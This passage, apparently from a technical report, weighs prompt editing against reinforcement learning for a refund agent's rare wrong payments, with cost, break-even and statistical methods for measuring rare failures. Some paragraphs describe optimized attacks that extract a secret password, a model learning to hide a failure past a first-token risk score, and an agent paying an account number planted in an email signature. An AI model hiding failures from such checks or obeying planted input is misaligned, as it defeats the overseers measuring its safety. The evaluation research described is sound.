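Weight training does better when the model already has the relevant instruction but can't carry it out consistently. GRPO beat GEPA by 6 points on AIME, and in experiments by Tiwari and colleagues, almost all the improvement on mathematics came from training the weights. In *Harness-R1*, fine-tuning the agent on 2,515 successful rollouts raised average success to 59.2%, compared with 53.6% from editing the harness. Nearly all of that difference came from ALFWorld, which involves long sequences of actions. The two methods were almost equal on WebShop, and editing the harness was slightly better on DBBench.

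Many of the refund agent's errors seem fixable by changing its instructions or the surrounding code. For example, a program can compare two account numbers perfectly. Training may help more with judging whether a customer's story is consistent over twenty messages, which is harder to reduce to a rule.

The retailer can find out which kind of error it has by adding the rule and then replaying the incident. If the error rate falls from 30% to 5%, the remaining failures are ones that the model makes despite having the right instruction. At that rate, more than half of GRPO groups of 16 would still be informative, which is enough to train the weights on the remaining failures.

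## The cost of computing power and when training pays

Once the retailer has changed its instructions and code, it has to decide whether training on the remaining failures is worth the money. Training an agent involves generating rollouts, running the agent's environments, scoring the results, updating the weights and testing the new version.

### Where the time goes

In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed the training of a model with 8 billion weights to fix software bugs on 32 GPUs. An average step took 366 seconds, of which generating text took up 54%, updating the weights 23%, starting the environments 15%, and other overheads the rest. Steps in which an environment failed to start properly averaged 513 seconds. The group's production training had such failures about once every ten steps.

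Other studies give rollouts a larger share, partly because they count the environment's time together with the model's. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the combined share at over 70%, close to the earlier study's combined 69% for text generation and environment start-up. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured 81.8% in *PEARL*, even though rollouts had four times as many GPUs as weight updates. The share was about 95% when weighted by the number of GPUs at work.

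The environments are cheap to run. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut et al., 2026) compared four ways of hosting them and found that a coding rollout of 150 actions took between 23 and 43 seconds, not counting the model's own time. A million such rollouts would take between 6,495 and 11,811 machine-hours, which would cost at most about $1,200 at an assumed $0.10 an hour. The cost is higher when slow environments leave expensive GPUs idle.

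Scoring can also leave GPUs idle. In the *RollArt* tests, four GPUs reserved for a judge model were busy only 7.4% of the time. Training the refund agent doesn't require a judge model, because a short program can check the agent's payments.

Testing takes a surprisingly large share of the computing power. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested their models every 100 steps by generating 16 answers to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. They generated 16,000 test answers for every 76,800 training answers, so testing accounted for 17% of the total. The retailer's share would probably be higher, because detecting rare errors requires much larger tests.

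### Why generation takes so long

A language model can read many tokens at once but writes them one at a time, and it has to go through its weights again for each new token. During one stretch of rollouts that Zhu and colleagues measured, writing accounted for only 3% of the tokens read and written but took 74% of the time.

An agent also has to take into account everything that has happened so far each time it acts. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) estimates from 100 coding rollouts that a typical rollout makes 35 calls to the model. The model writes about 7,700 tokens in total, but the earlier context adds up to about 749,000 tokens across those calls. Storing intermediate results reduces the cost of reusing this context but does not eliminate it.

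Extra GPUs speed up rollouts less and less, because the turns of a rollout have to happen in order. When Zhu and colleagues increased the number of GPUs for rollouts from 16 to 24, rollout time fell by only 10.3%. A few slow rollouts can also hold up a whole batch. *Heddle* (2026) reports that the slowest rollout in a coding task took more than four times as long as the median.

On-policy training repeats this expense after every update, because each update requires new rollouts. Many systems save time by continuing to generate rollouts with slightly outdated weights while other GPUs calculate the next update. Khatri and colleagues got the best results when they let the weights used for rollouts fall up to eight updates behind. Overlapping the two steps reduces waiting, but each update still needs just as many rollouts.

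Training needs more rollouts when failures are rare. When Gao and colleagues used DAPO, which replaces groups of rollouts that provide no training signal, some steps generated up to 5.7 times the intended batch. The refund agent would need far more, at 625 times the intended batch.

Replaying incidents changes the balance of computing between generating attempts and updating the model's weights. Sixteen attempts that start just before a mistake share most of the conversation, and the agent may have to write only a few new lines in each. *psRL* (2026) argues that speeding up generation alone is no longer enough when attempts share an opening. A retailer that trains on replays should therefore also avoid processing the same opening 16 times during the weight update.

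### What more computing power buys

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how performance improves with computing power. Their best combination of methods, ScaleRL, follows an S-shaped curve:

$$R(X) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (X_{\text{mid}}/X)^b}$$

Here *X* is the computing power used so far, *R* is the success rate, *R*₀ is the starting rate, and *R*ₘₐₓ is the ceiling. Training achieves half the possible gain when *X* reaches its midpoint value, and *b* sets how steep the curve is. When *b* is 2, roughly the value for ScaleRL, reaching 90% of the gain takes three times as much computing power as the midpoint, and reaching 99% takes about ten times as much.

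Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on mathematics problems, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. The ceiling depended on the method, so extra computing power could not always make up for a poor choice of method. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Many other popular refinements mostly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling.

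The simple model of rare failures given earlier, in which each update lowers the failure rate *p* in proportion to *p*², produces the same kind of curve. It has a ceiling of 100% and *b* equal to 1:

$$p(X) = \frac{p_0}{1 + X/X_{\text{mid}}}, \qquad X_{\text{mid}} = \frac{1}{\eta p_0}$$

with *X* now counted in updates. The midpoint is inversely proportional to the starting failure rate, so rarer failures take longer to halve.

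ScaleRL's measurements can't confirm this for the refund agent. Its ceilings varied by about 2 percentage points across repeated runs, which is 200 times the agent's failure rate. ScaleRL also permanently drops any problem that the model solves at least 90% of the time, which would remove nearly every refund conversation.

A newer test also suggests caution about predictions outside mathematics. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs and extended both to nearly twice the computing power. The predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. One run kept improving at a steady rate with each doubling of computing power while the other began to level off, although the two kinds of curve had looked almost identical over the first 200 steps.

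With a large budget, making training data more varied may help more than adding data of the same kind. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, trained 849 models on artificial tool-use tasks. As the amount of data grew, adding different tools and databases helped more than adding tasks. This suggests that the retailer would gain more from varying the order records and payment systems in its simulations than from generating more conversations about the same records and systems.

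### Training more or thinking longer

The retailer could also use more computing power while the agent is working, by letting the model reason for longer before it acts. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares this approach with training, using OpenAI's published charts for its o1 reasoning model. Giving the model 100 times as much computing power for reasoning raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in computing power for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training would take a 10,000-fold increase. The training curve for o3, the next model, is consistent with this, rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

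*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, argues in reply that the evidence is thin. The estimate relies on the slopes of a few points, and better algorithms can make the training curve steeper. In the ScaleRL study, for example, the new recipe improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. The reply also objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's computing axis. That objection applies to Ord's original post, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, but the later paper includes a labelled version that confirms the hundredfold range.

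The 10,000-fold figure is therefore a rough estimate from one company's early reasoning models. Ord's more general point is that training is a one-off cost, while thinking costs money in every conversation. That holds whatever the exact ratio, and it matters more to the retailer than the ratio does.

If the agent's text costs $0.10 per conversation, making it think three times as long in every conversation would add $20,000 a month. By Ord's estimate, training would need ten times as much computing power for the same benefit. If the retailer had already spent $25,000 on training, it would have to spend another $225,000, which would pay for about 11 months of the extra thinking. But limiting the longer thinking to the riskiest 1% of conversations would add only $200 a month. That would be a far cheaper first experiment than training, though it would help only with errors that the model can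 catch by thinking for longer. None of these charts measures failures as rare as one in 10,000.

### The burden on small teams

Reinforcement learning also takes people. Shen and colleagues began with 32 GPUs and three researchers, and found the usual approach difficult to carry out because it requires isolated environments for the agent to act in, software to coordinate thousands of rollouts, and a distributed training system. They say that recent papers on reinforcement learning for coding agents average 12 or more authors. Author counts are a crude measure of work, and the three papers they list as examples have 9, 15 and 9 authors, but reinforcement learning does add complexity.

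Their alternative, SERA, uses only supervised fine-tuning. A stronger model, the teacher, changes some code in response to a vague instruction and writes a description of the change. The teacher then tries to reproduce the change from the description alone. A program compares the two versions line by line, and the second becomes a training example if enough lines match, so nobody has to write or run software tests.

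| Method | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| SkyRL-Agent (reinforcement learning) | 4,601 | $9,202 |
| DeepSWE (reinforcement learning) | 9,180 | $18,360 |
| SERA (supervised fine-tuning) | 960 | $1,920 |

SERA matched DeepSWE on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, at about a tenth of the cost. Shen and colleagues estimate from a curve fitted to smaller runs that SERA could match SkyRL-Agent's score of 39.4% for $352. Their claim that SERA is 26 times cheaper than reinforcement learning comes from this estimate.

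This is strong evidence for trying supervised training first when a team wants a generally competent agent, but it doesn't carry over well to rare, costly errors. SERA worked about equally well however strictly the program checked the teacher's changes, perhaps because the model was mainly learning to find its way around code. But a refund that is right in most respects and goes to the wrong account still loses $20,000. SERA also depends on a teacher better than the model being trained, and Shen and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning may be the only option when none exists.

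One training run may also not be enough, because in their results, scores typically varied by 1.2 percentage points between runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. They estimate that reliably detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 15 runs, and published prices for a single run don't include the cost of the others.

### What low-rank adapters save

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lowers the cost of the weight update. It freezes the model's original weights and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, beside them. For each large matrix of weights *W*, the model uses

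$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where *A* and *B* are two much smaller matrices and γ is a fixed scale. Thinking Machines, whose experiments with tiny adapters appeared earlier, calculates that a training pass needs slightly more than two-thirds of the usual arithmetic. The model still has to process the text and pass error signals back through its layers, but it skips calculating a change for every original weight.

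The saving in memory is larger. Training all the weights usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model, while training an adapter takes only slightly more. A survey, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), cites an experiment in which adapters matched or slightly beat full training on human preferences while using far less memory.

But adapters do not reduce the computation needed for rollouts. *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this on a small control network with about 676,000 weights. Adapters cut the computation in the backward pass, which calculates the update, by 43% to 50%, but increased the computation needed to run the network by 0.6% to 7.3%. If updates take 23% of the time in a training step, as in the *RollArt* measurements, cutting update time by a third shortens the step by only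 about 8%.

The practical advantages may matter more to the retailer. One server can hold several adapters for the same base model, so the retailer could run the old and new versions side by side and return to the old one quickly. Training an adapter also takes less memory, so the retailer might be able to use hardware it already has.

### The price of a hundred failures

If the retailer wants to see 100 failures in realistic simulated traffic, it needs about a million rollouts. At an assumed $0.50 each, they cost $500,000, or $5,000 per failure. The total is 27 times what Shen and colleagues calculate for all of DeepSWE's training.

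The $0.50 is probably high. Shen and colleagues put the cost of generating and training on one coding example at $0.09 to $0.52, depending on the model. At $0.09, a million rollouts would still cost $90,000.

Replay is much cheaper when the agent often repeats its error. If it does so in 30% of replays, each failure costs about $1.67 to produce. A run of 100 updates with 512 rollouts each would cost about $25,600 and contain thousands of failures, though they would become less frequent as the agent improved.

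Self-distillation can need even fewer samples. The 840 replies in CARE's final update would cost $420, even if each cost as much as a full refund conversation ($0.50). But Jiang and colleagues also needed constant inspection, written corrections and repairs to faulty tools. If inspection cost $0.10 per conversation, the retailer would pay $10,000 a month, about 24 times the cost of the samples. Checking payments against the accounts would avoid most of this cost, but someone would still have to investigate each wrong payment.

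### The break-even rule

Training pays if the losses it prevents exceed the cost of training, testing and any new errors. If the new version will serve *N* conversations before something replaces it, the condition is

$$N(p_0 - p_1)\,C > K_{\text{train}} + K_{\text{test}} + N\ell$$

where *p* with subscripts 0 and 1 is the failure rate before and after training, *C* is the failure cost, the two *K* terms are the costs of training and testing, and ℓ is the average loss per conversation from new errors.

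Suppose training halves the refund agent's failure rate to one in 20,000, saving $1 per conversation, or $100,000 a month. Assume that engineering and investigation cost $100,000, and that 200,000 simulated test conversations cost another $100,000. Ordinary rollouts add $500,000, for a total of $700,000, while replays add about $25,000, for a total of about $225,000. The table shows how long it would take to recover each total if there are no new errors.

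| Failure cost | Conversations a month | Monthly saving | Months to recover $700,000 | Months to recover $225,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $20 | 100,000 | $100 | 7,000 | 2,250 |
| $2,000 | 100,000 | $10,000 | 70 | 23 |
| $20,000 | 10,000 | $10,000 | 70 | 23 |
| $20,000 | 100,000 | $100,000 | 7 | 2.3 |
| $20,000 | 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

At a given failure rate, ten times the traffic has the same effect on the saving as ten times the failure cost. But a smaller retailer also has to wait longer for incidents to replay, because its 10,000 conversations a month produce only one serious error.

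How long a version stays in use can determine whether training pays. If the retailer expects to switch to a new base model in three months, its agent will handle 300,000 conversations before then, and training will save $300,000. That covers the cost of replay training but less than half the cost of training on ordinary traffic. The incidents and the replay environment remain useful with the next model, but the trained weights may not.

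New errors can quickly cancel the saving. If the update makes a $20 mistake more common by one percentage point, it costs $20,000 a month, a fifth of the saving. If it sends another 10% of conversations to staff, at $5 each, it costs $50,000. Such side effects are possible, since Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics consistently improved mathematics but made some other skills worse, and that two models trained on the same problems often changed in opposite directions.

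The retailer should also compare training with the cheapest alternative rather than with doing nothing. Suppose a few lines of code that check account numbers would prevent 80% of the losses. Training that halved the remaining 20% would save $20,000 a month, so the retailer would recover the cost of replay training in about 11 months and the cost of training on ordinary traffic in about 35 months. Rewriting prompts with GEPA, which needed fewer rollouts than GRPO in its published tests, could also reduce the losses left for training to prevent.

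#### Whether to wait for lower prices

Training becomes more attractive as computing power gets cheaper, because the cost of a failure, such as a wrong payment of $20,000, stays the same. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In one of its examples, the cost of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, fell to about a third in eight months, a rate equivalent to a factor of about five a year.

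If the retailer's rollouts follow this trend, the $500,000 bill will fall to between $50,000 and $100,000 in a year. Waiting would save at least $400,000 but allow $1.2 million in losses that training now would prevent, so a retailer with no cheaper way to reduce its errors should not wait. If each failure cost $2,000, waiting a year would allow only $120,000 in such losses and would make sense.

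The retailer has little reason to delay replay training until computing power gets cheaper. Rollouts account for only about $25,000 of the cost, so a year's fall in prices would save at most about $22,500. The retailer would lose more than that by waiting a year if training could prevent even $2,000 of losses a month. Much of the remaining cost comes from investigating incidents and building the replay environment, which cheaper computing power would do little to reduce.

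## Measuring whether a rare failure has become rarer

Before the retailer counts any savings from training, it needs evidence that wrong payments really have become rarer. The most direct method is to run the new version and count its failures. If every conversation fails with probability *p*, the chance that *N* conversations contain no failure is (1−*p*) to the power *N*, which falls to 5% when

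$$N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Under the rule of three, if an agent makes no serious errors in *N* conversations, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*N*. Establishing a rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 conversations without a serious error. The refund agent handles that many in nine days.

However, a better version could easily fail this test. If training had halved the failure rate, 30,000 conversations would contain 1.5 errors on average, and the chance of seeing none would be only 22%. The retailer could allow one error if it tested about 47,000 conversations, or two if it tested about 63,000. With the 200,000 simulated test conversations in the earlier cost estimate, it could allow up to 12 errors, and a version with half the old failure rate would pass about 79% of the time.

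### Comparing two versions

The rule of three compares the new version with a fixed number, but the retailer doesn't know its old failure rate exactly. Ten errors in 100,000 conversations are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 10,000. To compare two versions with failure rates *p*₀ and *p*₁, the retailer must run each for about

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

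conversations. The 7.85 reflects two common standards: a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The table starts from a failure rate of one in 10,000.

| Reduction in failure rate | Conversations per version | Expected errors, old and new | Months of the retailer's traffic |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 2.2 million | 220 and 165 | 44 |
| 50% | 471,000 | 47 and 24 | 9.4 |
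| 75% | 174,000 | 17 and 4 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 107,000 | 11 and 1 | 2.1 |

The last row is rough because the formula becomes less accurate with so few errors.

Confirming that training had halved the error rate would take over nine months, with half the customers still using the old version. If the rate had halved, the old version would make about 24 more errors than the new one in that time, and those extra errors would cost $470,000. A retailer that expects to change its base model in three months would have only about a 35% chance of detecting the improvement before then.

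Old records can shorten the test. If the retailer had a year of reliable records for the old version, covering 1.2 million conversations, it would need about 213,000 conversations from the new one. Even with unlimited records, it would still need about 157,000. But fraudsters, products and business rules change over a year, so errors might fall for reasons unrelated to training. Running both versions at the same time avoids this problem.

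### Eleven failures in 559 conversations

Failures were much more common in Meituan's tests, but the counts were still small. The range of about 1.1% to 3.5% given earlier for its final model, which had 11 confirmed bad cases in 559 simulated conversations, is a Wilson interval. For a measured share *r* among *n* cases, its 95% limits are

$$\frac{r + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

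For the previous version, which had 23 bad cases, the range is 2.8% to 6.1%.

Both versions were tested on the same 559 cases, so the overlap between these ranges doesn't settle whether the last round helped. The best comparison uses only the cases where exactly one version failed. If the versions shared no failures, a split at least as uneven as 23 to 11 would arise by chance about 6% of the time. If they shared eight, the split would be 15 to 3, and the chance would be under 1%. An operator that tests successive versions on fixed cases should therefore report how many failures the versions share. Jiang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these simulated tests, and they warn against drawing conclusions from a difference of a few cases.

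In their live results, customers rated the final version 1.73 points above GPT-5.4, with a *p*-value of 0.47, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur 47% of the time if the two were equally good. This does not show that they are equal. The *p*-value implies that the data are consistent with anything from the final version trailing by about 3 points to leading by about 6.

The retailer would learn little about the refund agent's serious errors from a test of this size. If the agent passed all 559 cases, the retailer could conclude only that the agent's failure rate was below about one in 190.

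### Evidence from 271 million driverless miles

Driverless taxis show how much direct evidence it takes to measure a serious, rare failure. Waymo, which operates them in several US cities, compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five areas the comparison covers.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
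|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row implies about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three observed crashes are consistent with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8 over the same distance. Even the top of that range is far below 58, so the data show a large improvement over human drivers, but they leave Waymo's rate of serious crashes uncertain by a factor of 14. Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles to detect a difference.

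The comparison also depends on the human benchmark. Waymo weights the human crash rates toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adjusts the human injury rate for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It makes no such adjustment to the rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments. The figures exclude freeways, and none of the cities has much snow.

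An independent study supports the main result. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) analysed 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. It found 68% fewer crashes of all kinds, but 4% more in Austin. However, Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that IIHS president David Harkey warned that current data collection is not good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

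Judging a single software update is much harder than comparing the whole fleet with human drivers. If an update doubled Waymo's rate of serious crashes, detecting the change would take about 2.1 billion miles with each version, by the same calculation as for the refund agent. Clubic reports that the fleet added 50 million miles in three months, so at that pace the test would last about 21 years. Waymo pools all its software releases in the crash analysis because splitting the miles would weaken the statistics. It evaluates each new release separately against acceptance criteria before putting it on the road.

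### Inducing failures and reweighting them

Importance sampling, which RePULSe uses to find bad outputs for training, can also estimate a failure rate from much smaller tests.

Suppose all the refund agent's serious errors come from situations where it fails 30% of the time, and training cuts this to 15%. The retailer could detect the improvement with about 118 replays per version, instead of 471,000 ordinary conversations. The replays would have to cover many different situations, since 118 replays of one incident would show only that the agent has improved on that incident.

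Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, describe the ideal way to choose test cases. If *d*(*x*) is how often case *x* occurs in real use, the ideal test draws it with probability

$$q^*(x) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[x \text{ fails}]\; d(x)}{p}$$

where the indicator is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Every draw is then a failure with a weight of exactly *p*, so a single draw would give the right answer. Nobody can build this test without already knowing the answer, but an algorithm can approach it in steps. It runs some cases, treats the worst few percent as failures, and shifts the sampling towards cases like them. It then repeats this with a stricter definition of failure. A refund test might start with $20 mistakes and work up to $20,000 ones.

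*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of estimating a failure rate in a small grid world. An agent had to reach a goal without touching a moving block of lava, and it failed about 0.4% of the time. Direct counting took an average of 19,306 episodes to produce a stable estimate of that rate, while a method that learned to move the lava into the agent's way produced nearly the same estimate in 552.

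The method requires a simulator that the tester can adjust. Like reweighting training batches, it also requires a good estimate of how often each risky case occurs in real use, such as how often real customers lie to the refund agent.

A search can also find one kind of failure and miss the rest. If half the refund agent's errors were of a kind that the test never sampled, the estimate would converge to half the true rate, and a larger sample would only make it look more precise. Corso and colleagues use several sampling methods at once to cover more kinds of failure. The mixture can also include ordinary traffic. If ordinary traffic supplies half the cases, no weight can exceed 2, so a few unexpected cases can't dominate the estimate, but a rare failure may still not appear in the sample.

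### Estimating a new version from old logs

Off-policy evaluation tries to avoid new trials altogether. It takes conversations that the old version handled and reweights them according to how likely the new version would have been to take the same actions:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

If the new version is a tenth as likely as the old one to make a particular wrong payment in the logs, and otherwise behaves identically, that payment gets a weight of 0.1. The retailer could estimate the benefit this way without risking any money.

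As noted earlier, a language model's weights multiply one ratio per token, so a few outputs can dominate the estimate. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) measures this problem with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose the new version changes the probability of each token by about 10%, up or down, independently of the others. The effective sample size is then roughly the number of conversations multiplied by *e* to the power −0.01*T*, where *T* is the number of tokens per conversation. A month of 100,000 conversations would give an effective sample size of about 670 if each contained 500 tokens, but less than five if each contained 1,000.

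*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) cites a proof that, under some assumptions, the variance of importance sampling estimates grows at least exponentially with the length of the task. A common remedy is to weight each step separately, but *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that this does not always reduce the variance.

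Old logs are more useful when an update changes only one decision, such as whether to refer a payment to staff. The probability ratios for all the other decisions are then 1. But the old version must sometimes have made each choice, and the retailer must have recorded the probabilities of those choices. If the old version never referred a certain kind of payment, the logs contain no evidence about what happens when the agent refers one.

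#### Filling the gaps with targeted trials

Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, call such gaps audit blind spots. If the old version never takes an action that the new one takes, more logs from the old version cannot fill the gap. Their method, CAD, therefore adds a limited number of new trials, called probes. It chooses them to minimize

$$\Psi = \sum_{s,a} \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)}$$

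where *d* is how often the new version takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *q* is how often the combined logs and probes contain that pair. The smallest possible value is 1, when the two match. An upper bound on the estimate's mean squared error is proportional to Ψ divided by the number of trials.

As a simplified example, suppose the new refund agent asks for proof of account ownership in 10% of conversations and the old one did so in 0.01%. If Ψ is calculated only from whether the agent asks, it is about 101. Adding 5,300 probes that all ask for proof to 100,000 old conversations lowers Ψ to about 1.05. In practice, the probes must be conversations that can really occur, which CAD includes as a constraint.

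Li and colleagues found that CAD estimated performance more accurately than logs alone or other ways of choosing probes in two simulated tasks and a driving study based on real-world logs. But its criterion reflects how often a situation occurs, not how much an error there would cost. If a dangerous situation occurred in one in 10,000 of the new version's conversations and one in a million logged ones, it would add only 0.01 to Ψ. The retailer should therefore reserve some probes for situations where errors would be expensive, however rare.

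Another approach is to train a simulator on the logs and have it respond to the new agent. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) use a simulator that generates each response as a whole instead of token by token, so that an early mistake doesn't affect the rest of that response. Errors can still build up over several steps. The simulator ranked agents well on several multi-turn tasks, but telling which agent is better on average is much easier than measuring a failure rate of one in 10,000.

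### Forecasting from near misses

A conversation can be risky even if it ends well. The refund agent may pay the right account but have had a 2% chance of choosing the wrong one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such probabilities to predict failures too rare to appear in a test of limited size. They measure each input's elicitation probability, the chance that it makes the model produce the unwanted behaviour. When the behaviour is a specific piece of text, they can compute this probability in a single calculation, without repeated sampling.

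The method converts each probability *p*(*x*) into a score:

$$\psi(x) = -\log\big(-\log p(x)\big)$$

Among the riskiest inputs, the logarithm of the share of inputs scoring above a given value often falls roughly linearly as that value rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of inputs expected in deployment.

Suppose the riskiest 1% of refund conversations each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong payment, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a one-in-10,000 chance. Between these two thresholds, the negative natural logarithm of the probability falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Extending the line gives another fall of a third for each tenfold increase in conversations. The riskiest conversation in 10,000 would then have about a 0.2% chance of a wrong payment, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

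Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts designed to elicit dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a normal distribution of scores. The tested method's average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the errors must have been very large.

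These forecasts could give the retailer an early warning, but they are too imprecise to show that an update has halved its failure rate. They also assume that the test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution.

#### Where the forecast goes wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the same forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. The risk was the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion weights.

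They split the error in predicting the highest deployment score into three main parts:

$$\text{forecast} - \text{highest score} \approx T + C - G$$

*T* is noise from having only a few high scores. Its distribution differs between models only in scale, and with the usual way of fitting the line, it tends to make the forecast too high. *C* comes from curvature, and it makes the forecast too low if high scores become rare more slowly than the straight line implies, or too high if they become rare faster. *G* appears when deployment contains a rare, risky kind of input that the test lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low.

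Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even if the test and deployment distributions are very similar overall, their highest scores can differ by any amount when the deployment is large enough.

#### Training a model to be predictable

Since *C* and *G* depend on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. Each time, they fit a line to the test set, use it to predict the highest deployment scores, and train the model to reduce the squared error of those predictions.

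A model could also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment without a safeguard, squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The main method therefore blocks any part of the update that would raise an individual risk score. Changes to one input can still affect another, so the researchers measured the risk again after training.

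The method was tested in two artificial settings where a risky kind of input was usually missing from the test set but present in deployment. In the first, a language model had to keep a password secret. Optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so most test sets of 44 prompts contained none, while most deployments of 891 contained at least one. Training with the method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to lower its risk, or correcting the forecast afterwards, reduced the error less than sixfold.

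In the second setting, an agent moved through grid layouts, about 0.15% of which contained many traps. The new method reduced squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for higher reward, which reduced it by a factor of 15. Correcting the forecast afterwards raised these factors to 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training. The new method also reduced the worst loss on new layouts to less than a third of its original value. Reductions of 14 and 60 times in squared error mean that typical errors became about four and eight times smaller.

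The improvement was smaller on the toxic prompts. A version of the method that changes the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. Earlier attempts with the main method had ruined the model's replies, apparently because the penalty meant to preserve its normal behaviour acted at the wrong point in the text.

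Training against a risk score can also hide a failure instead of preventing it. The password score covered only the first token, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion weights. Before training, 388 of them revealed the password, 170 of those only after the first token, and after training none did. The retailer should likewise check whether the money reached the right account, not just whether the agent's first choice of account became safer.

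#### What the test set cannot reveal

Two refund agents can behave identically in every test conversation but differ when an email signature contains an account number. One handles the number safely, while the other nearly always sends the refund to that account without checking. If the test contains no such emails, both agents get the same scores, so any forecast based on those scores will be the same for both and wrong for at least one.

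If such emails appear in one conversation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing none. By the rule of three, the retailer would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one such email. Forecasting helps most when a risky situation is much more common than the failure. If the agent fails in 1% of conversations of a certain kind, a test can include many such conversations before it fails in one.

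Training for predictability doesn't remove this limit. The simulated deployments used in training contained the rare inputs, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested the models only on new examples of the same kinds. They prefer forecasting to importance sampling partly because deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even in a test. That danger is small for a refund agent tested in a system that cannot pay out real money, so the retailer can use both methods.

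### Checking for new failures

An update can also fix one error and introduce another. Suppose the new version stops paying the wrong accounts but issues a duplicate refund in one of every 20,000 conversations. A test of 559 conversations would have a 2.8% chance of containing this error, and a test of 10,000 would have a 39% chance.

Regression testing, which checks that an update has not broken something that used to work, should therefore begin with known incidents. The retailer can keep every past incident as a test. If it replays one 300 times without an error, it can conclude that the agent fails less than 1% of the time in that situation. After a year, the retailer would have 120 incidents, which would require 36,000 replays per update. At $0.50 each, these would cost about $18,000, or less if the replays start just before the mistake.

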